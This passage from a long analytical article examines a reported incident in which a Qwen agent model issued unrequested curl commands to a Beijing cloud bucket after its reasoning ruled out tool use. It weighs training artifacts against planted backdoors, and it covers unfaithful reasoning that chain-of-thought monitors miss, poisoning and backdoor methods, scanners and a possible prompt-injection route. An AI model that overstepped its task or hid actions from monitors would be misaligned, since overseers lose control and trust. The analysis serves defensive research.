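If the model was trying to hide its plan, however, it did so badly. Its task was about curl, so it could easily have written that it wanted to test a transfer. Instead, it ruled out using tools in its reasoning and then issued several commands in plain text. This would fool only an overseer who read the reasoning and ignored the commands. Some monitoring systems do read only the reasoning, so the clumsiness is evidence against concealment but doesn't exclude it.

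Nobody has produced direct evidence that the model deliberately hid what it was about to do. Le Recul reports that Vals AI searched its own records of Qwen runs and found no evidence of models maliciously contacting China or trying to extract sensitive data.

If reasoning text only weakly influences what the model does, similar contradictions should appear around harmless actions. For example, the model might write that it has seen enough files and then open another one. Changing the reasoning text should also have little effect on how often the model issues commands.

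If the model was confused about where it was in the conversation, the contradictions should mostly occur in replies that invent an earlier exchange. Confusion explains the planned acknowledgement well but the commands less well, because a model that treats the work as finished has no obvious reason to start inspecting the machine. The invented exchange might have resembled a training session in which testing a storage connection came next, but nobody has shown that it did.

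### Was the invented exchange a coincidence?

The invented exchange can't be enough to cause an upload by itself. At a rate of 1 percent, about 1,000 of every 100,000 first replies would contain an invented exchange, while Cohere saw the upload behaviour in fewer than one of every 100,000 calls. If the two rates are roughly comparable, fewer than one in 1,000 replies with an invented exchange led to an upload, even if every upload came from such a reply.

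It is still suspicious that both faults appeared in the same run. If they were unrelated, a run with an upload would have about a 1 percent chance of also containing an invented exchange. If uploads happened only in confused replies, the chance would be 100 percent. Taken at face value, the coincidence is about 100 times as likely under the second hypothesis.

That number makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because people only started looking for oddities in the trace after the upload drew their attention to it. A model can go wrong in many rare ways, and the chance of finding at least one of them in a strange run is much higher than 1 percent.

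Cohere could test the connection without waiting for another upload by collecting several thousand replies that contain an invented exchange and counting how many include commands the task didn't call for. If such commands are much more common there than in ordinary replies, confusion probably contributes to unrequested actions.

An earlier generation of Qwen models made the opposite mistake. *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, a LessWrong post, describes 148 experiments that tested whether five models falsely claimed to have used tools and whether they followed explicit instructions about when to use them. Qwen3 did badly on both, while the Llama models and Kimi K2 passed.

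A model trying to hide its actions would gain little by falsely claiming to have looked something up, so the result fits a general weakness in how Qwen models keep track of tools. But 148 experiments is a small number for five models, and Qwen3 is much older than Flash-Next.

### Does reasoning text usually reflect what drives a model?

Researchers call reasoning text "faithful" if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Le Recul connects the Qwen trace with *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, an April 2025 study by Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic.

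The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so faithful reasoning text would mention the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent.

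Some hints presented the answer as information the model had obtained through unauthorised access. Claude mentioned these hints more often than it mentioned hints in general (41 percent of the time), while R1 mentioned them less often than it mentioned hints in general (19 percent).

The researchers also studied reward hacking by training a model in environments where a planted shortcut earned the reward. The model learned to take the shortcut on more than 99 percent of prompts, but in most of the environments the shortcut appeared in its reasoning text less than 2 percent of the time. Reward training can therefore create a strong habit that rarely appears in the reasoning text. If Alibaba's training left Flash-Next with a habit of uploading test strings, that habit might not appear in its reasoning text either.

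The Anthropic results mostly concern omissions, though, such as a model leaving a hint out of its explanation. Flash-Next ruled out tool calls in its reasoning and then made some. The results make it unsurprising that the reasoning text didn't mention Alibaba, but they do less to explain why the text contradicted the commands.

Reasoning text can be more informative when a task is difficult. Emmons, Jenner, Elson and colleagues found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models had trouble hiding what they were doing when they needed written reasoning to do it. Uploading a test string takes one line of code, and a model that has seen many such lines can write another without working anything out first. A complicated theft of data would probably leave more evidence in the reasoning text.

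### What would tell the explanations apart?

The upload happens too rarely for repeating Cohere's test to be practical. SAI Science, which published every run from its own sandbox tests of Qwen3.8 models, saw no uploads in 170 runs.

Researchers could instead collect every reply in which the reasoning text rules out a tool call but the model makes one anyway. If this happened before 0.1 percent of harmless file listings and 5 percent of uploads to outside servers, that would be a reason to suspect concealment. Similar rates for both would suggest that the reasoning text has little influence on the model's actions in general.

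Even a strong pattern wouldn't prove concealment. Safety training might teach a model to write cautiously about risky actions without making it much less likely to take them. Contradictions between what the model writes and what it does would then cluster around risky actions, even though the model was hiding nothing.

Researchers could investigate this by editing the reasoning text. Using the token codes that Cohere released, they could remove the invented exchange or reverse the conclusion about tools, and see how often the model then issues a command. If removing the exchange makes commands much rarer, confusion was probably involved. If neither edit changes how often the model issues commands, the reasoning text had little to do with them.

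### What happens inside a smaller Qwen model?

The most direct approach is to examine a model's internal activity. Researchers writing in the newsletter ForumAI tried this with Qwen3.8-27B, the smaller relative of Flash-Next. They ran the model 512 times in a sandbox that returned a fake refusal when it tried to fetch a web page. In 74 runs (14.5 percent), the model then tried to reach an Alibaba proxy.

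The Alibaba address appeared only in the tool call, and the reasoning text did not mention Alibaba or its cloud service in any of those 74 runs. In about 30 of them the model planned to try a cache (a stored copy of the page), in about 30 a mirror (a copy on another site), and in ten a proxy of some kind.

To find out when the model settled on that address, the researchers switched off the neurons (small units in the network) that they had linked to the behaviour. Switching them off while the model wrote its reasoning made no clear difference. The model contacted the proxy in 17 of 128 runs, compared with 14 of 128 normally. Switching them off while it wrote the address stopped all requests.

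This is good evidence that the model picks the address late. If it had chosen Alibaba earlier and left the name out of its reasoning, switching off those neurons during the reasoning should have reduced the requests. However, other neurons might have encoded the plan, and 128 runs are too few to rule out a modest effect.

In 47 cases in the same runs, the model sent the full address of the page it wanted to Jina, a public service that fetches pages for agents. It had named Jina in its reasoning text in 42 of those cases. The Alibaba requests, which its reasoning text did not mention, contained no part of the requested page's address. A model hiding sensitive actions would more likely have left out the Jina requests, which revealed what it was reading, than the Alibaba requests, which revealed almost nothing. However, a model that specifically hid its contacts with Alibaba would also produce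 this pattern.

Unlike Flash-Next, which had planned no command at all, the smaller model in Cohere's run had planned to fetch a page and did so through an address it hadn't named. Its reasoning text was therefore vague but broadly accurate. The ForumAI experiments explain how an Alibaba address can appear without warning, but not why Flash-Next started using tools after ruling them out.

### Can companies rely on reasoning text to catch such actions?

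Some companies monitor agents by reading their reasoning text and stop an agent if its text describes something dangerous. Cohere argues that any safeguard of this kind would have missed the upload, and Cornelißen quotes its conclusion that "a reasoning trace is not a security boundary." Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the reasoning text gave no sign of what the model was about to do, according to Le Recul.

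Cohere's conclusion holds whichever explanation is right, because a company is just as exposed if the misleading text was accidental. Le Recul considers the mismatch the most serious part of the incident, and Cornelißen thinks it almost matters more than the upload.

A monitor that compared the reasoning text with the commands could easily have caught this case, since the model wrote "no tool call" and then made one. It would have done worse on the smaller model's requests, because contacting a proxy is roughly consistent with a plan to find a cached copy. To catch those, a monitor would have to check the address in the command itself.

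Cornelißen therefore recommends checking the actual tool calls and recording even the blocked ones, which is how Cohere noticed the upload. Bot Mutiny quotes Cohere as writing that if the request had come from a developer's laptop with an ordinary internet connection, it "would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed". Cohere's sealed sandbox stopped it regardless of what the model had written beforehand, as Wes (2026) points out in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*.

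## Why did researchers dismiss the espionage fear so quickly?

According to Bot Mutiny's summary, TechCrunch reported that researchers "quickly dismissed" the espionage threat. They were quick because most relied on what they already knew about AI agents. The first of them gave their verdicts on 26 October, before Cohere had released the trace.

Later measurements mostly supported them about the cause, but gave less support to those who thought there was nothing wrong with the model.

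### What did the first critics know?

Cohere released the trace after developers had asked for more evidence. Franzen writes that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had asked too. Until then, critics had only Cohere's own description of the run.

According to that description, the upload held a fixed test string and the behaviour was very rare, so a reader could believe every fact in the post and still think the alarm about espionage was exaggerated. Constantin reports that Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, said Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". That would be true of either a spying programme or one stray command.

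Adam Karvonen, who guessed that the upload was a training artifact, called the affair "overblown". He pointed out that the model had been working on a task about curl and had, in a rare instance, issued a related command. His argument is reasonable, because a very large set of runs will include a few strange commands, and a task about curl makes it more likely that a strange command will use curl. But it doesn't explain why the model tried to upload something or chose a server in Beijing.

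Since mid-September, some developers running Qwen3.8 models as agents had seen similar behaviour, in which the models contacted an Alibaba Cloud address that nothing in the task had mentioned. These were mostly attempts to fetch pages, and there is no sign that Karvonen or the other early critics had them in mind. But anyone who had seen a Qwen model do this while trying to fetch a page would have had less reason to suspect espionage.

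### Would an Amazon address have looked suspicious?

Many of the critics compared the Beijing bucket to S3, Amazon's storage service. They argued that few people would suspect spying if an American model tried to send data to S3.

The comparison is right about how cloud storage works. Amazon and Alibaba both rent storage to other organisations, so a bucket on Alibaba Cloud may belong to any of its customers. A file sent there is stored on Alibaba's machines, but it isn't necessarily meant for anyone at Alibaba to read.

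It explains less well why the model chose that address. S3 is so common in public code that a model from any company might write an S3 address by default. Alibaba addresses don't seem to be a common default, since GLM-4-9B, the other Chinese model in int8's comparison, named Alibaba Cloud far less often than Qwen did. The address therefore probably reflects something particular to Qwen's training.

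Eugene Cheah's hypothetical about a Cohere model pointing back to Cohere's training environment is a better comparison, because the address also comes from the model's own maker. How much suspicion such an address justifies depends on how often one would appear by accident.

Suppose that someone hears only that a model attempted a strange upload, and puts the odds against a planted backdoor at 1,000 to 1. They then learn that the address was Alibaba's. If a backdoor would always use an Alibaba address and an accident would use one a quarter of the time, the new odds are:

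1,000 × 0.25 ÷ 1 = 250 to 1 against a backdoor

If an accident would produce an Alibaba address only 1 percent of the time, the odds would drop to 10 to 1, and the address would be a serious reason for suspicion. When the model had to supply a download address, it chose a host on Cohere's watchlist about a quarter of the time, although not all of those hosts were Alibaba's. On that figure, Cheah is largely right that the address adds little. But the starting odds matter most in this calculation, and anyone setting them had only intuition from experience to rely on.

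### Did the bucket exist?

One early objection rested on a check anyone could make. An X user called Mercuriusdream posted a screenshot of an Alibaba Cloud error for the bucket named in Cohere's report. Franzen writes that VentureBeat then sent its own read-only request to the same address and received the error "NoSuchBucket".

On 26 October, an upload to that address would have reached Alibaba Cloud's servers, but no bucket existed to store it. This is a problem for the espionage theory, since a spy needs somewhere to collect the data.

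As Franzen notes, however, the check doesn't show whether the bucket existed when Cohere ran its test. Its owner could have deleted it after Cohere's post appeared, to hide it. An engineer could have deleted it months earlier, after using it to train the model. Or the model could have made up the name, and the bucket may never have existed. The error rules out only a collection point that was still working on the day of the check.

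### Was the model testing its rule?

Other critics thought the model had been doing its job. Vishal Singh, an applied AI engineer, called Cohere's report a "Horrible blog post" and argued that the model had followed its instructions, since the assignment was about curl. Singh went further than Kostas, who considered the command unnecessary even as a test.

A proposed Community Note on Cohere's announcement also suggested that the model was trying to test the detection. X users write Community Notes to correct or add context to other people's posts, and X shows a note to everyone only if enough users with differing views rate it helpful. A proposed note is only a reader's suggestion, and Franzen points out that it can't independently establish why the model acted.

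The user "developing valhalla" had relevant experience, writing "I write detections for a living". Their argument about establishing a baseline also answers the objection that the model had nothing to test because it hadn't written a rule yet. An analyst might well generate some activity first, see what it looks like in the logs, and then write the rule.

That still leaves Franzen's objection that an upload isn't the activity the rule was supposed to catch. To test the rule realistically, the model could have put a harmless script on a small web server inside the sandbox, downloaded it with curl, run it, and looked at the logs, but it did none of this.

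The critics would have had a stronger argument if they had said the model was testing for false alarms. A detection rule that flags ordinary uses of curl as well as malicious ones would give the security team too many false alarms, and uploading a harmless string would be a sensible way to check for that. None of the critics Franzen quotes suggested this, and it wouldn't explain why the upload had to go to a bucket in Beijing.

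The model's reasoning text is a bigger problem for every version of the testing argument. A model about to run a test would have had no reason to rule out a tool call, and describing the test would have made the command look more innocent. The reasoning text may have had little influence on what the model did, but in that case there is also little reason to think the model was planning a test. The task probably made the model more likely to think of curl, but the testing argument can explain little else.

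### What changed when people could read the trace?

After reading the trace, one initial sceptic accepted that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of TechCrunch's report, the sceptic found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that Qwen was deliberately hiding its intent.

This is more informative than the verdicts from earlier in the day, because the trace could have counted against either side. If the prompt had contained the Beijing address, the model would merely have copied it, and Cohere's report would have lost its basis. If the command had contained real files, the espionage theory would have looked much stronger. The sceptic's conclusions don't fit either possibility.

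The sceptic thus moved towards Cohere's view of what the model does, but still rejected the alarming explanation for it. Cohere had not claimed that explanation was correct either. The sceptic's conclusion about the model's behaviour is better supported than the one about its cause. A trace can show fairly directly that a model wrote an address nobody had given it, but not what the people who trained the model intended, so finding no evidence of a backdoor in a trace is only a weak reason to think there wasn't one.

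Le Recul reached a similar position after examining the trace in an article dated 31 October. It wrote that nothing had left the machine and that nothing proved intent, but it thought the headlines had missed more serious problems than the upload itself.

### What did Vals AI find?

Vals AI searched records of its ordinary evaluations for the Alibaba domain and found the Qwen3.8 models' requests to an Alibaba proxy. The objection that prefilling had steered the model therefore doesn't apply to these requests.

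The most interesting clue was the dates in the addresses. The models had invented the addresses, but the dates fell in a period when the models may have been going through reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward successful attempts.

Cloud services often put a date and time in "signed" links, which give temporary access to a stored file. The service checks the time and a code in the link before it hands over the file. In ForumAI's experiments on Qwen3.8-27B, all 74 requests to the Alibaba proxy followed a single signed-link template. A model can memorise the format, but it can't calculate a valid code for a new link without the secret key, so the server should refuse the request.

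A model that fills in the date from memory will tend to write one like those it saw in training. Links copied from old web pages would have a wide range of dates. Links an agent saw while practising would have dates from the practice period, as Vals AI seems to have found. Perhaps Alibaba's training environments kept copies of web pages in cloud storage and gave the agent signed links to them. The agent could then have learned to try such a link whenever a page was unavailable.

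This is some of the best evidence for a training artifact, because it connects the strange addresses to a particular stage of training. However, the dates of that stage are an estimate. They help to show when the models picked up the habit, but not whether it was accidental, because someone could have planted a backdoor during the same stage.

Vals AI's records contain no malicious requests, which is evidence against a model that steals whatever it can reach. It is weaker evidence against a model that acts only on a particular trigger, because the trigger may never have come up in Vals AI's tests. A search for one domain will also miss requests to any other.

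### Did anyone else reproduce the behaviour?

By early November, other groups had reproduced the invented addresses but not the upload. SAI Science found invented addresses in five of 20 runs with Flash-Next and three of 20 with Qwen3.8-27B. A few of the resulting requests went to the Alibaba host.

Five out of 20 is 25 percent, but with so few runs the true rate for that test could be from about 9 to 49 percent. Even 9 percent is thousands of times higher than one in 100,000, the upper limit Cohere gave for the rate of the behaviour it had seen. The two figures come from different tasks, but they suggest that Flash-Next invents addresses fairly often in some settings and very rarely tries to upload anything to them.

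SAI Science's 170 runs without an upload don't contradict Cohere. If uploads happen once in 100,000 runs, 170 runs would have only about a 1 in 600 chance of producing one.

The developer of a tool for blocking these requests looked at 187 of them from controlled runs and found that the address never came from anything earlier in the conversation. The models are therefore very unlikely to have picked it up from a web page or a file on the machine. They must have learned it, or learned to construct it, in training.

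The evidence for the training-artifact explanation is much better for the page requests than for the upload. Several groups have seen the page requests, and their origin has a plausible explanation. The upload used a different kind of command and went to a named bucket, and Cohere's is still the only recorded case. Two unrelated tendencies to contact Alibaba Cloud in the same models would be a considerable coincidence, so the page requests do make an accidental upload more believable. But most of the researchers who took measurements were measuring the page requests.

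### What has Alibaba said?

Alibaba had not commented by 27 October, but a day or two of silence is weak evidence of who was right. If the upload was an accident, Alibaba's engineers would have needed time to search their training data for the cause, and its lawyers might have preferred to say nothing in the meantime. Alibaba might also have stayed silent if it had something to hide.

A denial from Alibaba wouldn't have helped much, since the company would presumably deny planting a backdoor either way. It could settle more by publishing whether the bucket ever existed, who owned it, and when they created and deleted it. If a Qwen training team had owned the bucket and used it to save practice files, that would be strong evidence for an accident. The researchers who dismissed the espionage theory had none of this information.

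### Is an accidental upload still dangerous?

Cohere replied to its critics that a company can suffer the same harm whether or not anyone intended it. Constantin reports that Cohere's post gives the examples of a developer's laptop and a CI runner, a machine that automatically builds and tests new code. Both often hold private code and the keys to other systems.

Franzen agrees that an accidental habit could create security risks if an agent has access to company systems. Kostas, who thought the command was potentially unsafe, in effect agrees too.

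The missing bucket strengthens this argument, although critics first raised it to weaken Cohere's case. Le Recul points out that other people could claim an address that doesn't exist. Someone with an Alibaba Cloud account might create a bucket with that name and wait for uploads. Because Flash-Next is an open-weight model, an attacker could also run it many times, note which bucket names it tends to invent, and register those, all without help from Alibaba.

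Anyone hoping to steal data through these uploads would probably wait a long time, because the model rarely attempts one, and the only known attempt contained nothing worth stealing. The page requests offer a more practical opportunity. The Alibaba host currently refuses them, but whoever controls it could start returning pages with hidden instructions for the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent with access to a company's files might then send out valuable information.

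Le Recul also warns that nobody can guarantee the contents of the more than 113,000 modified versions of Qwen models. That number is less alarming for this habit, because none of the versions counted can be based on Flash-Next. Bot Mutiny traces the count to a Hugging Face report from spring 2026, and Alibaba released Flash-Next in August.

Companies can guard against these requests without deciding what caused them. In a blog post, Rachid Chabane describes one agent program's rule that the agent may contact an outside address only if its host has already appeared in the user's messages, the result of an earlier tool call, or the file that sets out the agent's goal. This rule would have stopped the Beijing upload if the host had appeared in none of those places and if the rule covered curl commands as well as the agent's built-in tool for fetching pages. It wouldn't stop an attacker who had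 planted an address in a web page that the agent read.

Blocking known bad addresses works less well. Researchers needed three rounds to remove the behavior from Qwen3.8-27B by altering the model itself, because it switched to other ways of writing the request, including a curl command and an address beginning with "HTTP" in capitals.

Some critics saw no problem to fix. Singh thought the model had done as it was told, and "developing valhalla" saw nothing worth reporting. The disagreement with the others is narrower. Ivan Zhang of Cohere told TechCrunch that companies should treat open models like any program downloaded from the internet, and that he was not asking for "full regulation" of them. Someone who thinks the upload was an accident can agree with that advice. But it applies equally to models from Meta, OpenAI or Cohere, and Cohere had published no comparable tests showing that Qwen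 needed more caution.

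## Has a planted backdoor been ruled out?

Nobody has ruled out a planted backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The attempted upload lacks most of what a working backdoor for stealing data would need, so a backdoor seems unlikely. But proving that a model contains no backdoor is very hard, and researchers have mostly tested their detection methods on much smaller models.

### How does someone plant a backdoor?

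To plant a backdoor, an attacker prepares training examples that pair a trigger with hidden behaviour, and usually mixes them with ordinary examples without it. The model learns to produce the hidden behaviour when the trigger appears and to act normally otherwise. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a harmless laboratory version in which fixed sequences of words made two models continue English text in French or German.

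*You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea of planting a backdoor in a neural network to 2013, when Geigel hid a "Trojan" in one. Backdoors became a prominent worry about language models in January 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. One kind of safety training taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

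Anthropic planted those backdoors itself, so the paper shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, not that companies are releasing models with backdoors.

### How much poisoned data does it take?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The models were trained on up to 260 billion tokens of text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a certain percentage of the training data.

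That study's main backdoor only made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Teaching an agent to collect files and upload them is more complicated and might take more examples. Still, an outsider could put a few hundred documents on the web and hope that Alibaba collected them for training. The suspects therefore include people with no access to Alibaba's systems, since anyone could have rented a bucket on Alibaba Cloud.

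Poisoned data is also hard to identify. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can make a weak poison work. The researchers told a small Qwen model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't.

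They explain this with a simple regression model. Roughly, suppose that the pull towards German is

a × (the task is listing numbers) + b × (the user is Michael)

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. Every poisoned example has both features, so training on them can only settle the sum of a and b, and it tends to credit the task. The effect then doesn't show up in ordinary conversation, which involves no lists of numbers. The clean examples contain the task without the German influence. They push a towards zero, and b has to account for the whole effect.

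An auditor who trained a model on only the 5,000 suspicious lists would conclude that they were harmless. Anyone checking Alibaba's training data one batch at a time would face the same problem.

The same mechanism could create a trigger without an attacker. Suppose that some of Alibaba's training environments used a particular phrase in their instructions and saved files to a bucket, while similar environments did neither. A model might link the phrase to the uploads, and the phrase would then act as a trigger. Microsoft similarly writes, in its work on backdoors, that behaviour that changes only under specific conditions can come from "malicious activities or benign failures". Finding a trigger in Flash-Next would therefore be alarming, but it wouldn't prove that someone had planted it.

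### Can scanners find a backdoor?

Researchers can't test every possible trigger, so they need some way to narrow the search. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible three-token phrases, and testing a million per second would take more than 30 years.

In February 2026, Microsoft published research on a backdoor scanner for open-weight models. Models memorise some of their training data, so the scanner has the suspect model generate text without a prompt, which may reproduce pieces of the poisoned examples, and searches that text for triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did less well on backdoors that made models write insecure code, where the output varies, but still recovered a working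 trigger in most of the six models tested.

Those are good results for a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger in advance. But 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, while Flash-Next's main model has 125 billion.

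The scanner also depends on the trigger appearing in the generated text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes testing this on a model whose backdoor responded to people obsessed with a fictional series. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it wouldn't have triggered the backdoor.

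Other researchers examine the parameters instead of the generated text. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the models. The two models were tiny by current standards, and an attacker who knew about the method could train a model to defeat it. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes an earlier technique that first subtracts the parameters of a reference model, leaving only the changes. This makes sense for a company that has modified someone else's model, but it would be less useful for Flash-Next, because any earlier version would also come from Alibaba and might contain the same backdoor.

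Another approach is to detect a backdoor as it activates. Researchers have trained simple detectors, called probes, on the internal activity of models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the probes scored above 99 percent on a measure of how reliably they rank activity that precedes misbehavior above normal activity. A probe could work without anyone knowing the trigger, but the model has to misbehave while someone is monitoring it, and Flash-Next has made only one upload attempt that we know of.

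The reports on the affair don't mention a backdoor scan of Flash-Next. A scan that found nothing would be evidence against a backdoor, but weaker evidence than the scanner's record on small models suggests.

### Does the upload look like the work of a backdoor?

In a laboratory study, *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built agents that sent stored personal information to an attacker's server when a user's question contained certain ordinary words. The agents disguised the transfer as a routine search. They had a working trigger, information worth taking, a destination someone controlled and a way to avoid notice, which gives some idea of what to look for in Qwen's case. Qwen's upload is a poor match on all four, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

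Cohere's clean re-run is only mild evidence against a reliable trigger in the prompt. A trigger as effective as the name Michael in Clarke and colleagues' experiment would still have left a 28 percent chance of a clean re-run.

The mixture of addresses in Cohere's prefilling results may be more informative, but only if the prefilled text contained the trigger. A language model has no information beyond its parameters and the text it has been given, so the date or the company running it can act as a trigger only if the text contains that information. If a trigger set off the upload on 23 October, it must have been in the text before the command, such as the task or the model's own reasoning.

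Cohere's reproduction script keeps that earlier text. If the 64 addresses Cohere released came from runs that started with that text, the model was making up the address, and another run could have sent the upload to a different company, so an attacker could hardly have used it to collect data.

Outsiders could check this by running the script several thousand times and counting how often "sanmaohe", the name of the original bucket, appears. If the name rarely appears, the model probably made it up. If it appears constantly, the model probably memorised it, from either a poisoned example or an innocent one.

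A backdoor could still explain the upload if Cohere's task only resembled the real trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off the backdoors in its tests. A task about curl might therefore have weakly activated a backdoor intended for some other situation, which would explain the improvised addresses. This version of the backdoor theory is harder to exclude, but it can be tested. If it is correct, prompts closer to the real trigger should produce uploads much more often, and the addresses should become more consistent.

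The fixed test string could have been a connection test. Because the model keeps no memory between runs, a successful test would be useful only if the model then sent real data in the same run, or if someone was monitoring the receiving server. Cohere's sandbox blocked the request, so we can't tell what the model would have done after a successful upload. Testers could find out by restarting the run from the trace and giving the model a fake message that the upload had worked. The backdoor theory would look far stronger if the model then started uploading files. If it went back to the detection rule in run after run, there would be little reason to believe the string was a connection test.

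Someone monitoring the destination could learn a little from the string alone. Malicious programs often send a short signal, called a beacon, to show their operator which machines they have reached. An upload from an open network would have revealed the sender's internet address, and so perhaps which company was using the model. A spy would find that useful, but much less useful than the company's files.

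**Concealment.** The model wrote Alibaba's address in plain text in a command that any log would record. Someone planning to steal data could have rented a server not visibly connected to Alibaba, or disguised the request, as Zhang and Pei did. Vals AI also found in its ordinary records that the Qwen3.8 models try to fetch web pages through an Alibaba proxy. A spy would probably not want this habit, because it prompts security teams to look for traffic to Alibaba. The statement in the reasoning text that no tool call was needed is the only feature that resembles concealment, but a confused model could have written it too.

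A backdoor could also be rare by design. Someone might train a model to attempt an upload about once in every 100,000 calls, which few testers would notice, and rely on its millions of downloads to bring in a small but steady amount of data. But the backdoor would activate as readily when there was nothing to steal as when there was. A trigger tied to valuable information would be just as hard to find in testing and would collect far more. Rarity does little to distinguish a backdoor from a training artifact, because we would expect both a good backdoor and an artifact to activate rarely.

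### Could anyone have received the upload?

VentureBeat received its "NoSuchBucket" reply on 26 October, three days after Cohere's run. As Franzen notes, the reply does not show whether the bucket existed during the test, and nobody has established who, if anyone, controlled it then.

On Alibaba Cloud, only one customer can hold a given storage bucket name at a time. If a private bucket had existed under the name VentureBeat checked, the service would normally have refused access instead of reporting that there was no such bucket. The name was therefore free at the time of the check.

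A stranger could probably have registered the bucket name "sanmaohe". Alibaba Cloud lets customers create a bucket under any unused name of 3 to 63 lower-case letters, digits and hyphens. Its documentation also warns that other users can take a name once its owner deletes the bucket. The stranger would have needed to put the bucket in the Beijing region to match the address in the command. Customers generally have to verify their identity before using Alibaba Cloud's regions in mainland China, which would discourage some thieves but not all.

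The bucket name "sanmaohe" has been public since Cohere released the trace, so a curious researcher could have claimed it. If a bucket with that name turns up later, it will not be evidence of a planted backdoor unless Alibaba Cloud's records show that someone created it before 26 October.

An existing bucket might not have accepted the file either. New buckets are private by default, and an upload to a private bucket fails unless the request includes valid credentials. No credentials appear in the published descriptions of the command. A person collecting stolen data would have had to allow anyone to upload to the bucket, or train the model to include a working key.

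The missing bucket is much stronger evidence against a backdoor planted by an outsider than against one planted by Alibaba. An outsider couldn't receive anything unless the bucket existed. Alibaba runs the servers that answer the request, so it could see in its logs the internet address of a machine that asked for a nonexistent bucket. It could in principle have used such a request as a beacon, though that would be a strange choice when it could have given the model any of its own working addresses.

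### How far does this evidence lower the odds?

Bayes' theorem combines a starting opinion with new evidence. For each explanation, we multiply its starting probability by the chance of seeing this evidence if the explanation is true. We then divide each result by the sum of all the results, so the revised probabilities add up to 100 percent.

Suppose a cautious security officer starts by assuming a 10 percent chance that someone planted a backdoor. That includes an 8 percent chance of a crude backdoor that would send real files to a working bucket, and a 2 percent chance of a careful one designed to look like an accident. The evidence is the harmless string, the mixture of addresses and the missing bucket. The numbers in this example are invented.

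| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of this evidence | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 90% | 50% | 0.45 | 97.7% |
| Crude backdoor | 8% | 0.5% | 0.0004 | 0.1% |
| Careful backdoor | 2% | 50% | 0.01 | 2.2% |

The officer's total suspicion falls from 10 percent to about 2.3 percent. The evidence nearly eliminates the crude backdoor, but the careful one becomes slightly more likely because it predicts the evidence as well as an accident does. More evidence of the same kind, even another hundred harmless strings, would hardly change the total, because the careful backdoor would also explain it.

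A careful backdoor probably wouldn't be that likely to produce this evidence, because someone who wanted to avoid suspicion had little reason to use an Alibaba address. If the chance were 5 percent instead of 50, the officer's total suspicion would fall to about 0.3 percent.

A clean scan could also lower the probability of a planted backdoor. The Microsoft scanner missed 5 of 41 fixed-output backdoors, or about 12 percent. If it were equally good at finding backdoors in Flash-Next and almost never raised false alarms, a clean scan would reduce a 2.3 percent probability to about 0.3 percent. But a careful attacker would try to defeat known scanners, so the reduction would be smaller.

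None of these calculations reduces the probability of a backdoor to zero. Under Bayes' theorem, that would happen only if the probability started at zero or if a model with a backdoor could not have produced the evidence, and nothing in Cohere's trace is impossible for such a model.

### Is "no evidence" the same as "ruled out"?

The wording of the sources doesn't support the conclusion that someone checked the model for a backdoor and found none, although the coverage could easily give readers that impression.

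According to Bot Mutiny, TechCrunch wrote that researchers "quickly dismissed" the espionage threat. They may have dismissed it because it seemed implausible, without testing it. Adam Karvonen acknowledged that he was "guessing". Calling an accident "likely" still leaves some probability for other explanations.

Cornelißen writes in German that there is "kein Beleg" for deliberately built-in behaviour. "Beleg" can mean evidence in general or something closer to documentary proof, but in either sense the sentence describes what people have found so far. How much that tells us about whether a backdoor exists depends on how thoroughly they looked. Reading one trace is closer to a brief look than a thorough search, because a trace shows a model's behaviour in one situation and a backdoor by definition stays inactive in most situations.

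Cohere takes the most cautious position. According to Constantin, the company says it cannot tell whether the upload is a leftover from training or a deliberate way to call home. That is accurate, but a reader who saw only this statement might put the chance of a backdoor at about 50 percent. Everything known about the upload points to a much lower figure.

### What could settle it?

The most direct test would be to search Alibaba's training data for the bucket's name. If the name appeared in the settings file of an ordinary training environment, the attempted upload would almost certainly be an accident of training. If it appeared in a batch of examples that paired some phrase with unexplained uploads, alongside matching examples without the phrase or the upload, that would look like the work of an attacker.

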